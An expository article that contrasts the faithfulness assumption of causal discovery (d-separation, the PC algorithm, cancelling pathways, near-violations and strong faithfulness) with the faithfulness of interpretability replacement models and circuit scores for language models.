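# The faithfulness assumption in causal discovery and the trustworthiness of interpretability replacement models

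## Causal graphs, network explanations and three meanings of "faithfulness"

Causal discovery is the branch of statistics that infers from data which variables influence which others. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain, in terms people can follow, how the internal workings of a neural network produce its output. Researchers in both fields present their findings as graphs, in which an arrow from one node to another stands for an influence. Both use the word "faithfulness" when they discuss whether such a graph deserves trust, but they mean different things by it.

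In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave an 18-layer language model the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and it answered "basketball" with 65% confidence. Their graph of this answer has two main routes: one from the words "plays" and "sport", which favours the names of sports in general, and one from the name Michael Jordan, which favours basketball. The researchers drew the graph from a stand-in, trained to imitate parts of the language model in a more readable form, rather than from the language model itself. What must be true for such a graph to show correctly how the language model reached its answer? Answering precisely requires some terms from causal modelling and the study of neural networks.

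### Variables, arrows and interventions

The nodes of a causal graph are variables, meaning anything that can take different values. Its arrows mark direct causal influences and never form a loop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines one variable as a direct cause of another if no other variable in the graph mediates the influence. Whether a cause is direct therefore depends on which variables the graph includes, and adding an intermediate variable can turn a single arrow into a chain.

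The arrows come from structural equations, one for each variable that depends on others. In the encyclopedia's example of a gas grill, the height of the flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if pressed, 0 if not), and how well the meat cooks equals the flame times a variable for whether there is meat on the grill. Each variable on the right-hand side of an equation gets an arrow to the variable on the left. The graph therefore shows which variables depend on which, but not the form of the dependence.

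Much of the mathematics of causal discovery uses linear equations. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference*, work with this small system:

X₁ = ε₁
X₂ = a₁₂X₁ + ε₂
X₃ = a₁₃X₁ + a₂₃X₂ + ε₃

The ε terms are independent random noise. Each a term is a fixed number that gives the strength of one arrow, and the arrow is absent when that number is zero. A one-unit rise in X₁ changes X₃ by a₁₃ directly and by a₁₂ × a₂₃ through X₂. If a₁₂ = 0.5, a₂₃ = 0.4 and a₁₃ = 0.3, the total effect is 0.3 + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.5.

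Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation and leaving the others unchanged. Suppose the grill's knob is on high and the meat is coming out well done, and then someone forces the flame to low from outside the system. To model this, we replace the flame's equation with "flame = 1" and solve the system again. The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level stays the same. On the graph, the intervention removes the arrows pointing into the flame and keeps the arrows pointing out of it.

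Pearl (2009), in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, uses a sprinkler to illustrate the difference between observing and intervening. The season influences both rain and whether the sprinkler is on, rain and the sprinkler each influence whether the pavement is wet, and a wet pavement may be slippery. A passer-by who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably did not rain. A person who turns the sprinkler on by hand learns nothing about the season. Pearl writes this intervention as do(sprinkler = on).

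### Reading independence off a graph

Causal discovery often relies on data collected without interventions, where the main evidence is conditional independence. Two variables X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if, once Z is known, learning Y gives no more information about X. In symbols, P(x | y, z) = P(x | z) for all values y and z that can occur together. For instance, once we know that the pavement is wet, learning the season does not help us guess whether the pavement is slippery.

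Under the Markov condition, which links the graph to the data, each variable is independent of everything not downstream of it, given its direct causes. We can use Pearl's d-separation rule to work out what this implies for any two variables. We trace every path between them, following arrows in either direction, and check whether the variables we already know about block it.

In a chain, such as rain → wet pavement → slippery pavement, the two ends are dependent, and knowing the middle variable blocks the path. In a fork, such as rain ← season → sprinkler, the common cause makes rain and sprinkler dependent, and knowing the season removes the dependence. In a collider, two arrows meet at the middle variable, as in rain → wet pavement ← sprinkler. This path is blocked as long as we know nothing about the pavement. Learning that the pavement is wet, or even just that it is slippery, opens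 the path, because ruling out rain then makes it more likely that the sprinkler was on. Pearl's other example of a collider is a graduate school that admits people for either high grades or musical talent. Among its students, the two traits are negatively correlated, even if they are unrelated in the general population.

If the known variables block every path between X and Y, they d-separate the two, and the Markov condition guarantees that X and Y are conditionally independent given those variables. Chains and forks imply the same conditional independences, while colliders imply different ones. A discovery method that relies on this evidence therefore cannot distinguish X → Y → Z from X ← Y → Z, and it usually returns a family of graphs that fit equally well.

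As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the Markov condition by itself never entails that two variables are dependent. Uhler and colleagues' system has an arrow between every pair of variables, so the condition implies no independences, and an analyst could draw such a graph for any three variables without violating it. Ruling out superfluous arrows requires the converse assumption, that independence in the data implies separation in the graph.

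### What a language model computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token's position. This list is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer's work as a sum:

stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

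Each component reads from the stream and adds its output back to it. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the input token's representation and the outputs of all earlier layers.

Attention moves information between positions in the text. For each position, it computes a set of weights over positions and uses them to add in a weighted mix of the information there. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number (one common choice sets negative numbers to zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron.

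A network of this kind is a system of structural equations. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) treat it as a deterministic causal model, without noise terms, in which an intervention fixes some internal quantity at a chosen value. They observe that in an obvious sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about such a model. But millions of weights and activations are not an explanation that a person can use.

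Individual neurons are of limited help because many respond to several unrelated concepts. A popular explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues still class this as a hypothesis. Neurons can respond to several concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own, and the usual methods for separating concepts can find interpretable units where there is no superposition.

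Those methods learn a large dictionary of features. Each feature is active on few inputs and often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as Michael Jordan or "say a sport". To make a layer more readable, researchers can replace its MLP with a transcoder, a wide network of sparsely active features trained to predict the MLP's output from its input. Doing this throughout the model gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues found that their largest replacement model for the 18-layer model, with 10 million features, chose the same next token as the original on half of their test prompts. To study a single prompt, they add back whatever the features failed to reproduce, so that the replacement model matches the original exactly on that prompt. They then draw the attribution graph from this corrected version.

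### Causal faithfulness

Causal discovery adds the assumption of causal faithfulness to the Markov condition. Uhler and colleagues define a distribution as faithful to a graph if it has no conditional independences beyond those the Markov condition entails. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) describes the Markov condition as the assumption that d-separation in the graph implies independence in the data, and causal faithfulness as the converse. The paper also lists two other common assumptions, that there are no unobserved common causes and that the graph has no cycles.

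In the pavement example, summer brings less rain and more sprinkling. If these two effects on the pavement happened to cancel exactly, season and wetness would be independent even though arrows lead from season to wetness, and the distribution would be unfaithful to the graph.

### Mechanistic faithfulness

Ameisen and colleagues use "faithfulness" for a relation between a replacement model and the original model. Their corrected replacement model reproduces every activation of the original on the prompt it was built for, but they warn that the two models may still use different mechanisms. They therefore perturb both models and compare the responses, and they call the degree of agreement "mechanistic faithfulness".

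They liken the situation to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. For example, the function x² and the straight line 4x − 4 both equal 4 at x = 2, so evaluating them there cannot distinguish them. At x = 4, the function equals 16 and the line equals 12. In this analogy, a prompt corresponds to the point x = 2, and a perturbation is a step away from it.

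The researchers tested the Michael Jordan graph this way. If its two routes run in parallel in the language model, suppressing the features on one should change the answer but leave the other largely unaffected. When they suppressed either the "sport" features or the "Michael Jordan" features in the original model, the output changed a lot and the other group changed comparatively little. This is good evidence for one fragment of one graph, but it does not show how closely the whole replacement model follows the original, which the researchers measure separately.

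### The circuit faithfulness score

A circuit is a selected part of a network's computation that supposedly accounts for some behaviour. To score it, researchers disable everything outside the circuit and see how much of the behaviour survives. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) does the disabling by mean ablation, which sets each outside component to its average value over a dataset. The score is

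(result with the circuit alone − result with everything disabled) ÷ (result with the full model − result with everything disabled)

where each result is an average over the dataset. Suppose the task measure is 5 for the full model, 1 with everything disabled and 4.2 with only the circuit running. The score is then 3.2 ÷ 4 = 0.8.

A perfect score is 1, but scores can go higher, because disabling components that work against the behaviour may improve it. Researchers disagree about how to treat scores above 1. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) caps these scores at 1 because the aim is to match the model. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) splits the score into two measures, both computed over a range of circuit sizes. One rewards circuits that perform well, and the other penalises any distance from the full model's behaviour.

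*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out that a high faithfulness score shows how much performance a circuit can support, but not how much the intact model depends on that circuit, since other components may compensate when it is gone. The paper therefore adds a second measure, for which researchers disable the circuit itself. The score can also mislead researchers who use it to choose between circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports running automated discovery methods with 30 random seeds per task and comparing circuits of equal size from the same method. In some pairs, the circuit with the higher score did worse on new data, and in one group of these pairs, choosing the higher-scoring circuit lowered performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

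Interpretability researchers don't agree on what the term means either. According to Barez and colleagues, they often call a circuit faithful only if it is both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, which is a stricter requirement than a high score.

### What each kind of faithfulness belongs to

Causal faithfulness is a property of a distribution and its graph. It can fail even when the graph is correct, as in the balanced pavement example. An analyst who sees the independence may then wrongly delete an arrow that belongs in the graph. Mechanistic faithfulness and the circuit faithfulness score, by contrast, are properties of an explanation. A low value means that the replacement model or circuit does not describe the network well, and a better one could raise it. A theorem about causal faithfulness therefore does not carry over to attribution graphs just because the word is the same.

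The two literatures are still worth bringing together. Researchers in causal discovery state the faithfulness assumption openly, and statisticians have studied in detail how it fails. Interpretability researchers are less open about their assumptions, according to *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026). In one common technique, they swap a component's activation for another value and record the change in output. The paper lists the assumptions needed to draw a causal conclusion from this, including that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways and that the swap does not activate dormant parallel circuits. The first of these is left unstated in one of the paper's examples, a well-known analysis of attention heads in the language model GPT-2 Small.

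When causal faithfulness fails or nearly fails, an analyst who relies on it can infer the wrong causal graph. Can an attribution graph go wrong in the same ways, even though the network's wiring can be inspected? And does drawing the graph from a replacement model introduce errors that don't arise in causal discovery?

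## Faithfulness in causal discovery and what happens when pathways cancel

An analyst who assumes causal faithfulness can infer the wrong causal graph even with unlimited data and perfect tests of independence. Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2024) give an everyday example in *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* Opening a window lets cold air into a room, but it also signals the thermostat to turn up the heating, and the extra heat exactly offsets the cold air. Because the two pathways cancel, the window and the temperature are independent in the data, just as they would be if the window had no effect on the temperature.

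### The definition and why discovery needs it

Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines (1993), in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, state causal faithfulness as a condition on a causal graph and the distribution it generates. For all sets of variables A, B and C, if C does not d-separate A and B in the graph, then A and B must be dependent given C.

Pearl calls this property stability and defines it in terms of the model's parameters, such as the strengths of the arrows in a linear system. A distribution is stable if all its independences would survive any other choice of parameters for the same graph. Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, treats stability as the stricter requirement, but the two definitions are equivalent for discrete variables and for linear systems with normally distributed noise. Meek (1995), in *Strong completeness and faithfulness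 in Bayesian networks*, proved that in both settings every graph has at least one faithful distribution. An independence that survives every choice of parameters must hold in that distribution too, so the graph entails it.

The minimality condition is a weaker way to rule out superfluous arrows, requiring only that no arrow can be removed from the graph without violating the Markov condition. But it helps little when the analyst does not know the order of the variables. Zhang and Spirtes (2008) point out in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference* that every ordering has a graph that satisfies both conditions, and graphs for different orderings usually have little in common. Causal faithfulness narrows the choice much further, often to a few graphs with the same connections and some of the same arrow directions.

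### The PC algorithm on three variables

The PC algorithm is one of the best-known methods that rely on causal faithfulness. It works as follows:

1. Draw a line without an arrowhead between every pair of variables.
2. For each pair, look for a set of other variables that makes the two independent. Start with the empty set, then try single variables, then pairs and so on, using only variables that still have a line to one of the two. On finding such a set, delete the line and record the set.
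3. Find every place where X and Z both have a line to Y but none to each other. If the set recorded for X and Z does not contain Y, draw X → Y ← Z.
4. Add any further arrowheads that follow, given that the graph has no cycles and that step 3 has already found the colliders of this kind.

Steps 2 and 3 depend on causal faithfulness because Step 2 treats a single independence as proof that there is no arrow, and Step 3 uses the recorded set to tell colliders from chains and forks.

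The method works well when faithfulness holds. Suppose X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and there is no other connection. X₁ and X₃ are correlated, but they become independent given X₂. The algorithm therefore deletes the line between them and records the set {X₂}. Because this set contains X₂, the algorithm does not mark X₂ as a collider, and it returns X₁ – X₂ – X₃ without arrowheads. Independence tests cannot determine the directions here because chains and forks imply the same independence relations.

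The room with the thermostat is different. Let X₁ be how far the window is open, X₂ the heating and X₃ the temperature, each measured as a deviation from its average:

X₁ = ε₁
X₂ = X₁ + ε₂
X₃ = −X₁ + X₂ + ε₃

The noise terms are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. This is Uhler and colleagues' three-variable system with a₁₂ = 1, a₁₃ = −1 and a₂₃ = 1. The covariance of X₁ and X₃ is a₁₃ + a₁₂a₂₃ = −1 + 1 = 0. Substituting the second equation into the third also shows why they are independent:

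X₃ = −X₁ + (X₁ + ε₂) + ε₃ = ε₂ + ε₃

X₁ has dropped out. The correlations in the whole system are:

| Pair | Knowing nothing else | Given the third variable |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| X₂ and X₃ | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| X₁ and X₃ | 0 | −0.58 |

The algorithm begins with the first column, finds the zero, deletes the line between X₁ and X₃ and records the empty set. It then tests the two remaining pairs given the third variable, and both lines survive. It never computes the −0.58, because it has already deleted the line between X₁ and X₃. In step 3, the algorithm returns X₁ → X₂ ← X₃ because X₂ is not in the recorded set. This graph misses the window's influence on the temperature and reverses the arrow from the heating to the temperature.

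Computing the −0.58 would not have helped, because the two causes in a collider also become dependent once we know the middle variable. A real collider can produce exactly the same data. Let X₁ have variance 1, let X₃ be independent of it with variance 2, and let X₂ = X₁ + 0.5X₃ + u, where u is independent noise with variance 0.5. The variances and covariances then match those of the room. Since the variables are normally distributed, these numbers determine the whole distribution, so no amount of observational data can distinguish the two systems.

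Methods that choose a graph by weighing fit against complexity make the same mistake. The true graph and the collider both fit perfectly, but the true graph has three arrows and the collider has two, so these methods choose the collider. Zhang and Spirtes note that when a faithful graph exists, it is simpler than any other graph that fits the distribution equally well, and that all standard model selection methods in statistics prefer it for this reason. Both graphs satisfy the minimality condition, so that condition can't distinguish between them.

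Two kinds of extra information would let the analyst recover the correct graph. The first is the order of the variables. If the analyst knows that the window comes first, then the heating, then the temperature, they need only check whether X₁ and X₃ are correlated given X₂ to decide if there is a direct arrow between them. That correlation is −0.58, so the arrow stays. Uhler and colleagues point out that the problem of faithfulness does not arise when the order is known. The second is the shape of the noise. Zhang and Spirtes cite a result by Shimizu and colleagues that in linear systems with non-normal noise and no unmeasured common causes, the distribution determines the full graph. The PC algorithm does not use the shape of the noise, because it only tests for independence.

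### Which interventions expose the error

An experiment can distinguish the two systems only if it intervenes on the right variables. The table compares the room to the collider that produces the same data.

| Intervention | Effect in the room | Effect if the collider were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Raise X₁ by 1 | X₂ rises by 1, X₃ does not change | X₂ rises by 1, X₃ does not change |
| Raise X₂ by 1 | X₃ rises by 1 | X₃ does not change |
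| Raise X₁ by 1 and keep X₂ fixed | X₃ falls by 1 | X₃ does not change |
| Raise X₃ by 1 | X₂ does not change | X₂ rises by 0.5 |

The most natural way to find out whether the window influences the temperature is to open it and see. This experiment supports the wrong graph, the collider, because the total effect of opening the window is zero. The collider even correctly predicts what happens when someone opens the window, but it fails once something changes the heating. For example, if the heating breaks down and stays at a constant level, opening the window cools the room, which the collider rules out.

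Cancellation can also involve a common cause. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines discuss an imaginary table that the statistician E. H. Simpson published in 1951, in which some patients receive a treatment and some do not. Among men, 8 of 13 treated patients and 4 of 7 untreated ones survive (62% against 57%). Among women, 12 of 27 treated patients and 2 of 5 untreated ones survive (44% against 40%). The treatment helps both groups a little, yet overall exactly half of the treated patients and half of the untreated ones survive, because women in the table receive the treatment more often and survive less often, which offsets the benefit. The distribution is faithful only to a graph in which treatment and survival both cause the patient's sex. Anyone who knows what the variables mean would reject that graph, but a method that assumes causal faithfulness would select it if the variables were unlabeled.

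### Why exact cancellation might be too rare to matter

The standard defence of causal faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. In the three-variable system, X₁ and X₃ are independent only if a₁₃ = −a₁₂a₂₃, so for any given a₁₂ and a₂₃, only one value of a₁₃ produces cancellation. If each choice of the three numbers is a point in a cube, the choices that cancel form a curved surface, which has no volume.

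Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved that this holds for linear systems in general, and Meek extended the result to discrete variables. Meek's proof uses the fact that an independence the graph does not entail can hold only where some polynomial in the parameters equals zero. In the example, the polynomial is a₁₃ + a₁₂a₂₃. Each such polynomial is nonzero for at least some parameters, so the set of parameters where it equals zero has zero volume. A graph with finitely many variables has finitely many independences, so all the unfaithful choices together still have zero volume, or "measure zero" in mathematical terms.

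Boeken and colleagues extended the idea beyond these two families. The set of all possible distributions has no standard notion of volume, so they used a notion of closeness instead. They proved that, among all distributions that satisfy the Markov condition for a given graph, the faithful ones form an open and dense set. "Open" means that a small enough change to a faithful distribution leaves it faithful, and "dense" means that there are faithful distributions arbitrarily close to any unfaithful one. This result does not automatically hold within the narrower classes of models that statisticians use, so they proved separate versions for several of these.

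None of these theorems by itself gives the probability of meeting an unfaithful system. Weinberger (2017), in *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences*, compares this to throwing an infinitely thin dart at a board with a line on it. The line has no area, but the probability of hitting it depends on how the player throws. To infer zero probability from zero volume, we have to assume that the parameters come from a smooth distribution, which never gives positive probability to a set of zero volume. In practice, this means that nothing tunes the parameters to one another exactly. Weinberger cites the philosopher Daniel Steel's more concrete version of this premise, that each parameter varies continuously, both on its own and when any of the others are known.

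Meek was cautious about what the theorem means for practice. He suggested that, with the limited samples that analysts have, the interesting problems come from near violations of faithfulness, which occupy volume in parameter space, unlike exact violations.

### Systems that hold something constant

Critics of the measure-zero argument point out that in many systems something does tune the parameters. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright and the economist Kevin Hoover argue that cancellation is likely when a policymaker aims for it. Weinberger recounts an example of Steel's in which a city improves its roads. People drive faster on the better roads, which would cause more fatal accidents, so the city hires just enough police officers to keep the number of deaths unchanged. The city's statistics would show no relation between road improvements and deaths.

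Andersen makes a similar argument about evolved systems. Rational numbers have measure zero among the real numbers, yet we often encounter them because we don't pick numbers at random. Biologists don't study systems with random parameters either. Organisms have to keep their temperature, salt levels and much else within narrow limits. Those whose mechanisms balanced poorly died out, and the survivors are also the organisms that scientists find interesting.

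Andersen's main example is sea slugs that live in estuaries, where salinity changes with the tides and seasons. These slugs can seal themselves off from the water, and their muscle cells have two ion pumps that together keep the balance of sodium and potassium steady. Andersen concludes that the salinity outside and inside the animal are independent over a range of conditions, even though several causal routes connect them. The evidence for exact independence is weaker than the argument requires, though. The physiological study Andersen quotes reports that the concentrations of both ions in the cells fall at low salinity and rise at high salinity, so the regulation looks strong but incomplete.

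Andersen describes the theorem's premise as the assumption that all parameter values are equally probable, but the theorem needs much less. Even if evolution concentrated the parameters tightly around the point of balance, exact cancellation would still have probability zero as long as they varied smoothly. Such tuning makes near-cancellation likely. In his reply to Cartwright and Hoover, Steel argues that cancellation is guaranteed if some process pushes the parameters towards balance and nothing else scatters them around it. The examples establish the first condition, but the second may well fail. The particular system and data determine whether the remaining scatter is large enough to reveal the dependence.

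Andersen answers that it makes little difference to a working scientist whether a violation is real or only apparent. Pathways that do not balance exactly can still seem to in the data. The imbalance may be smaller than the measurement error. A process may return to equilibrium within 50 milliseconds while the instrument takes a reading every 500 milliseconds, so that every disturbance is over before the next reading. Or a quantity may oscillate around its target at the same rate as it is measured, so that every reading falls at the same point in its cycle. *When Dependence Disappears* adds that the structure of nonlinear dynamical systems can weaken a dependence almost to nothing, without specially chosen parameters.

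In principle, a well-chosen intervention would reveal the hidden connection. But according to Andersen, choosing it requires knowing the graph, which is what the scientist is trying to find. This is too pessimistic for the room with the thermostat, since anyone can try all four interventions in the table. The objection is much stronger in a system with hundreds of variables. The obvious experiment may show no effect, and the scientist then has little reason to repeat it while holding a particular third variable fixed.

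### Is the cancellation a sign of a missing variable?

Weinberger offers a different reply to the objection from regulated systems. Within one population, the parameters of a causal model are fixed numbers, so talk of their probability is puzzling. Weinberger proposes that a parameter that "varies" depends on a variable the model leaves out. In the city, the effect of better roads on speeding depends on the number of police officers, which the city chose because it knew how roads and speeding affect deaths. Whatever determines the danger of speeding therefore influences both deaths and, through the city's decision, speeding. It is a common cause, and methods like PC already assume that the analyst has measured all common causes.

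In evolved systems, the cancellation involves selection bias instead. Running heats the body but also makes it sweat, which cools it, and the two effects roughly cancel. We see this in the animals we can study because animals without this balance died. Studying only survivors means conditioning on survival, which is a common effect of the heating and cooling mechanisms. This creates a relation between the two mechanisms even if they are unrelated in the full population, just as selection relates grades to musical talent at the graduate school that admits students for either one.

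The independence usually disappears once the analyst includes the missing variable. Suppose half of the rooms in a dataset have their thermostat switched off, so that opening the window does not affect the heating. The covariance between window and temperature is 0 in the rooms with a working thermostat and −1 in the others, or −0.5 overall. Conditioning on the thermostat's setting does not make window and temperature independent, because a conditional independence has to hold at every setting. Causal faithfulness would fail in the larger model only if the pathways cancelled at every setting. Weinberger thinks it reasonable to assume that there are no such necessary cancellations unless there is evidence for them.

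This shows that the usual counterexamples break other standard assumptions as well, but PC still returns the wrong graph for an analyst whose data come only from rooms with working thermostats. Weinberger accepts that analysts often lack the variables they need and cannot always avoid selection bias, and that the counterexamples might show only that these problems are more common than people thought.

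Some cancellations may also be coincidences, with no process coordinating the parameters. Pearl argues that these will be rare because each mechanism in a system can change independently of the others. Weinberger replies that independence does not make a coincidence improbable. Two independent coins that each land heads 90% of the time will usually both land heads. Weinberger thinks explanation and prediction give better reasons to discount coincidences. An unfaithful model leaves the exact match between its parameters unexplained. A faithful model also predicts the observed independence from its arrows alone, while an unfaithful one fits it only if its parameters are given suitable values. Cartwright objects that there is no reason to think the arrows are more fundamental than the parameter values. Even if Weinberger is right, these are reasons to prefer the faithful model when nothing is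 known about how likely cancellation is. They carry little weight in a field where balancing mechanisms are known to be common.

### Which violations leave a trace

Zhang and Spirtes call a violation of faithfulness detectable if the distribution is not faithful to any graph. The analyst can then tell that faithfulness fails without knowing the true graph. A violation is undetectable if the distribution is faithful to some graph other than the true one, as in the room with the thermostat.

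One of their detectable cases involves no cancellation. A right-handed terrorist is about to set off a bomb when a dog bites his right hand, so he presses the button with his left. The bite affects which hand he uses, and pressing the button affects whether the bomb explodes, but the bite doesn't affect the explosion because either hand will do. If the middle variable records whether he presses the button and with which hand, the bite and the explosion are independent whether or not we know its value. Under faithfulness, they would have to be dependent once we knew it if it were a collider, and dependent when we didn't if it were part of a chain or a fork, so no arrangement of the arrows fits.

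Cancelling pathways can be detectable too, depending on what the analyst measures. In another of their examples, birth control pills increase a chemical that promotes blood clots, but they also prevent pregnancy, which promotes clots too. Suppose the two effects cancel. If the data cover only the pill, pregnancy and clots, the true graph is a triangle, with an arrow between every pair, and the violation is undetectable for the same reason as in the room. If the data also cover the chemical, conditioning on either of two sets makes the pill and clots independent: the empty set, because the effects cancel, and the set containing the chemical and pregnancy, because it blocks both routes. The first set leaves out pregnancy and the second contains it, a conflict that cannot arise under causal faithfulness. PC stops at the first set it finds and wrongly draws pill → pregnancy ← clots. Zhang and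 Spirtes describe a more careful version, Conservative PC, which also checks the other sets and marks the direction of these arrows as unknown.

They also prove that if the Markov and minimality conditions hold, every undetectable violation of faithfulness involves a triangle of three directly connected variables in which some of the influences cancel. Graphs with fewer arrows can contain fewer triangles, so undetectable violations are less of a concern in sparse graphs.

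This is a partial answer to the objection from regulated systems. Zhang and Spirtes give the example of a thermostat, following a furnace and a building's temperature over time. Turning on the furnace now affects the temperature soon afterwards but not much later, because the thermostat corrects for it. No arrow directly connects the early furnace setting to the late temperature, so there is no triangle and the violation is detectable. Andersen finds this example too simple to represent biological regulation, and adds that the sea slug's two ion pumps do not form the triangle that Zhang and Spirtes' methods could detect. But their theorem implies the reverse, since the detectable violations are the ones outside triangles. The more serious difficulty for the biologist is that detection requires measuring the intermediate steps. Someone who records only the salinity outside, the salinity inside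 and the activity of one pump has just three variables, which form a triangle.

Detection also assumes that the analyst knows exactly which independences hold and has measured every common cause. When the influences in a triangle cancel exactly, no further test on the same observational data will help. Conservative PC, for instance, returns the same wrong collider for the room as PC does. Data from other populations may help, which is why Weinberger recommends studying the same variables in varied contexts. In a second building where the heating responds a little less to the open window, with a₁₂ = 0.8, the covariance between window and temperature is −0.2. With enough data, PC would keep the line it deleted in the first building.

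## Distributions that almost violate faithfulness

Exact cancellation requires parameters that match perfectly, but with limited data an analyst cannot tell a perfect match from a close one. In the room with the thermostat, suppose the window's direct effect on the temperature is −0.9 instead of −1, so that the heating slightly overcompensates for the cold air. The third equation becomes X₃ = −0.9X₁ + X₂ + ε₃. Substituting the second equation into it gives

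X₃ = 0.1X₁ + ε₂ + ε₃

X₁ and X₃ now have a covariance of 0.1, and the variance of X₃ is 0.01 + 1 + 1 = 2.01, so their correlation is 0.1 ÷ √2.01 ≈ 0.07. Causal faithfulness holds again, and with unlimited data the PC algorithm would keep all three lines.

To see how much data it would need, we can use the standard test for correlations, which Raskutti and Uhler (2013), in *Learning directed acyclic graphs based on sparsest permutations*, also use. It converts a correlation r into z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)). With n observations, the estimate of z is roughly normal with standard deviation 1 ÷ √(n − 3). A test at the 5% level finds a dependence when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true z must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard deviations from zero. Here the true z is 0.0707, so

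n ≈ (2.80 ÷ 0.0707)² + 3 ≈ 1,570

The analyst therefore needs roughly 1,600 observations. With 100, the test misses the dependence about nine times in ten. When it does, PC deletes the line between window and temperature and returns the same wrong collider as under exact cancellation.

The arrow that PC loses is fairly strong. Given X₂, the correlation between X₁ and X₃ is −0.54, and an analyst who knew the order of the variables could detect it with the same power from about 26 observations. The sample needed to detect the marginal correlation between X₁ and X₃ grows quickly as the direct and indirect effects come closer to cancelling. If the direct effect is −0.99, the marginal correlation is 0.007, and detecting it takes about 157,000 observations.

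### Pointwise and uniform consistency

PC will eventually find the dependence, whatever the imbalance, but no single sample size is large enough for every imbalance. *Uniform consistency in causal inference* (Robins, Scheines and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes the two guarantees involved. A test is pointwise consistent if, for each distribution P, the probability of a wrong conclusion goes to zero as n grows. It is uniformly consistent if the largest such probability over all distributions P goes to zero. (For distributions in which an effect exists, this definition counts only effects above some chosen size.) An analyst needs uniform consistency to choose in advance a sample size that keeps the risk of error below, say, 5%, because with pointwise consistency alone the required size depends on the distribution, which the analyst does not know.

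Their main example is smoking. Let X be the number of cigarettes a person smokes, Y a later measure of disease, and Z the unmeasured common causes of both:

X = aZ + noise
Y = bX + cZ + noise

All three variables have variance 1, so the covariance of X and Y is b + ac. If a = 0.9, c = −0.8 and b = 0.72, smoking has a large effect on disease, but the two are uncorrelated. Assuming causal faithfulness excludes this exact case but not b = 0.73, where the effect is just as large and the correlation is 0.01. For any sample size, there is a faithful distribution with a large effect that is indistinguishable in the data from one with no effect. Robins and colleagues use this to prove that no uniformly consistent test of the effect exists when Z is unmeasured. Their proof covers every procedure, including Bayesian tests and methods that score whole graphs.

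A randomised experiment solves the problem in this example. Assigning cigarettes by lottery removes the arrow from Z to X, so the covariance becomes b. In the room example, randomising the window alone would not help, because that experiment would measure only the small total effect.

### Requiring every dependence to exceed a threshold

One way to recover the stronger guarantee is to assume that near-violations do not occur. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (Zhang and Spirtes, 2012; first presented in 2003) defines λ-strong faithfulness for normally distributed variables. For a fixed λ between 0 and 1, the correlation between two variables given a set C must exceed λ in absolute value whenever C does not d-separate them. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary causal faithfulness. In the room with the −0.9 coefficient, the smallest of the six correlations is 0.07,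 so the distribution is strongly faithful for λ = 0.05 but not for λ = 0.1.

Zhang and Spirtes proved that under this assumption the usual algorithms are uniformly consistent without any changes, as long as the analyst has measured all common causes. But the assumption excludes weak arrows, which may well exist. Their alternative, the k-constraint, requires each correlation between two directly connected variables to be at least k times the strength of the arrow, with all variables scaled to variance 1. This allows weak arrows, provided that a small correlation always indicates a small direct effect. The window's arrow has a strength of 0.63 on this scale and a correlation of 0.07, so the room satisfies the k-constraint only for k up to about 0.11. Under the k-constraint, however, the algorithms must return "no conclusion" more often.

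### How much of the parameter space lies near a violation

The measure-zero defence no longer helps once the requirement is a correlation above λ. Uhler and colleagues calculated how often linear systems fail it. In their three-variable system, a covariance or conditional covariance is zero exactly where one of six polynomials is zero:

| Pair | Knowing nothing else | Given the third variable |
|---|---|---|
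| X₁ and X₂ | a₁₂ | a₁₃a₂₃ − a₁₂ |
| X₁ and X₃ | a₁₃ + a₁₂a₂₃ | a₁₃ |
| X₂ and X₃ | a₁₂²a₂₃ + a₁₂a₁₃ + a₂₃ | a₂₃ |

When the coefficients lie between −1 and 1, the possible systems form a cube, and each polynomial is zero on a surface in it. Three of the surfaces are flat and three are curved. The surfaces have no volume, but the systems with a correlation of at most λ form a layer with positive volume around each one. When λ = 0.1, the layer around the flat surface a₁₂ = 0 alone takes up 10% of the cube.

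Larger and denser graphs have more surfaces. With ten variables and an arrow between every pair, there are 45 pairs and 256 possible conditioning sets for each, which gives 11,520 correlations that could come close to zero. The polynomials also have higher degrees, because they sum products of coefficients along longer paths. Surfaces of higher degree can bend more and so have more area within the cube.

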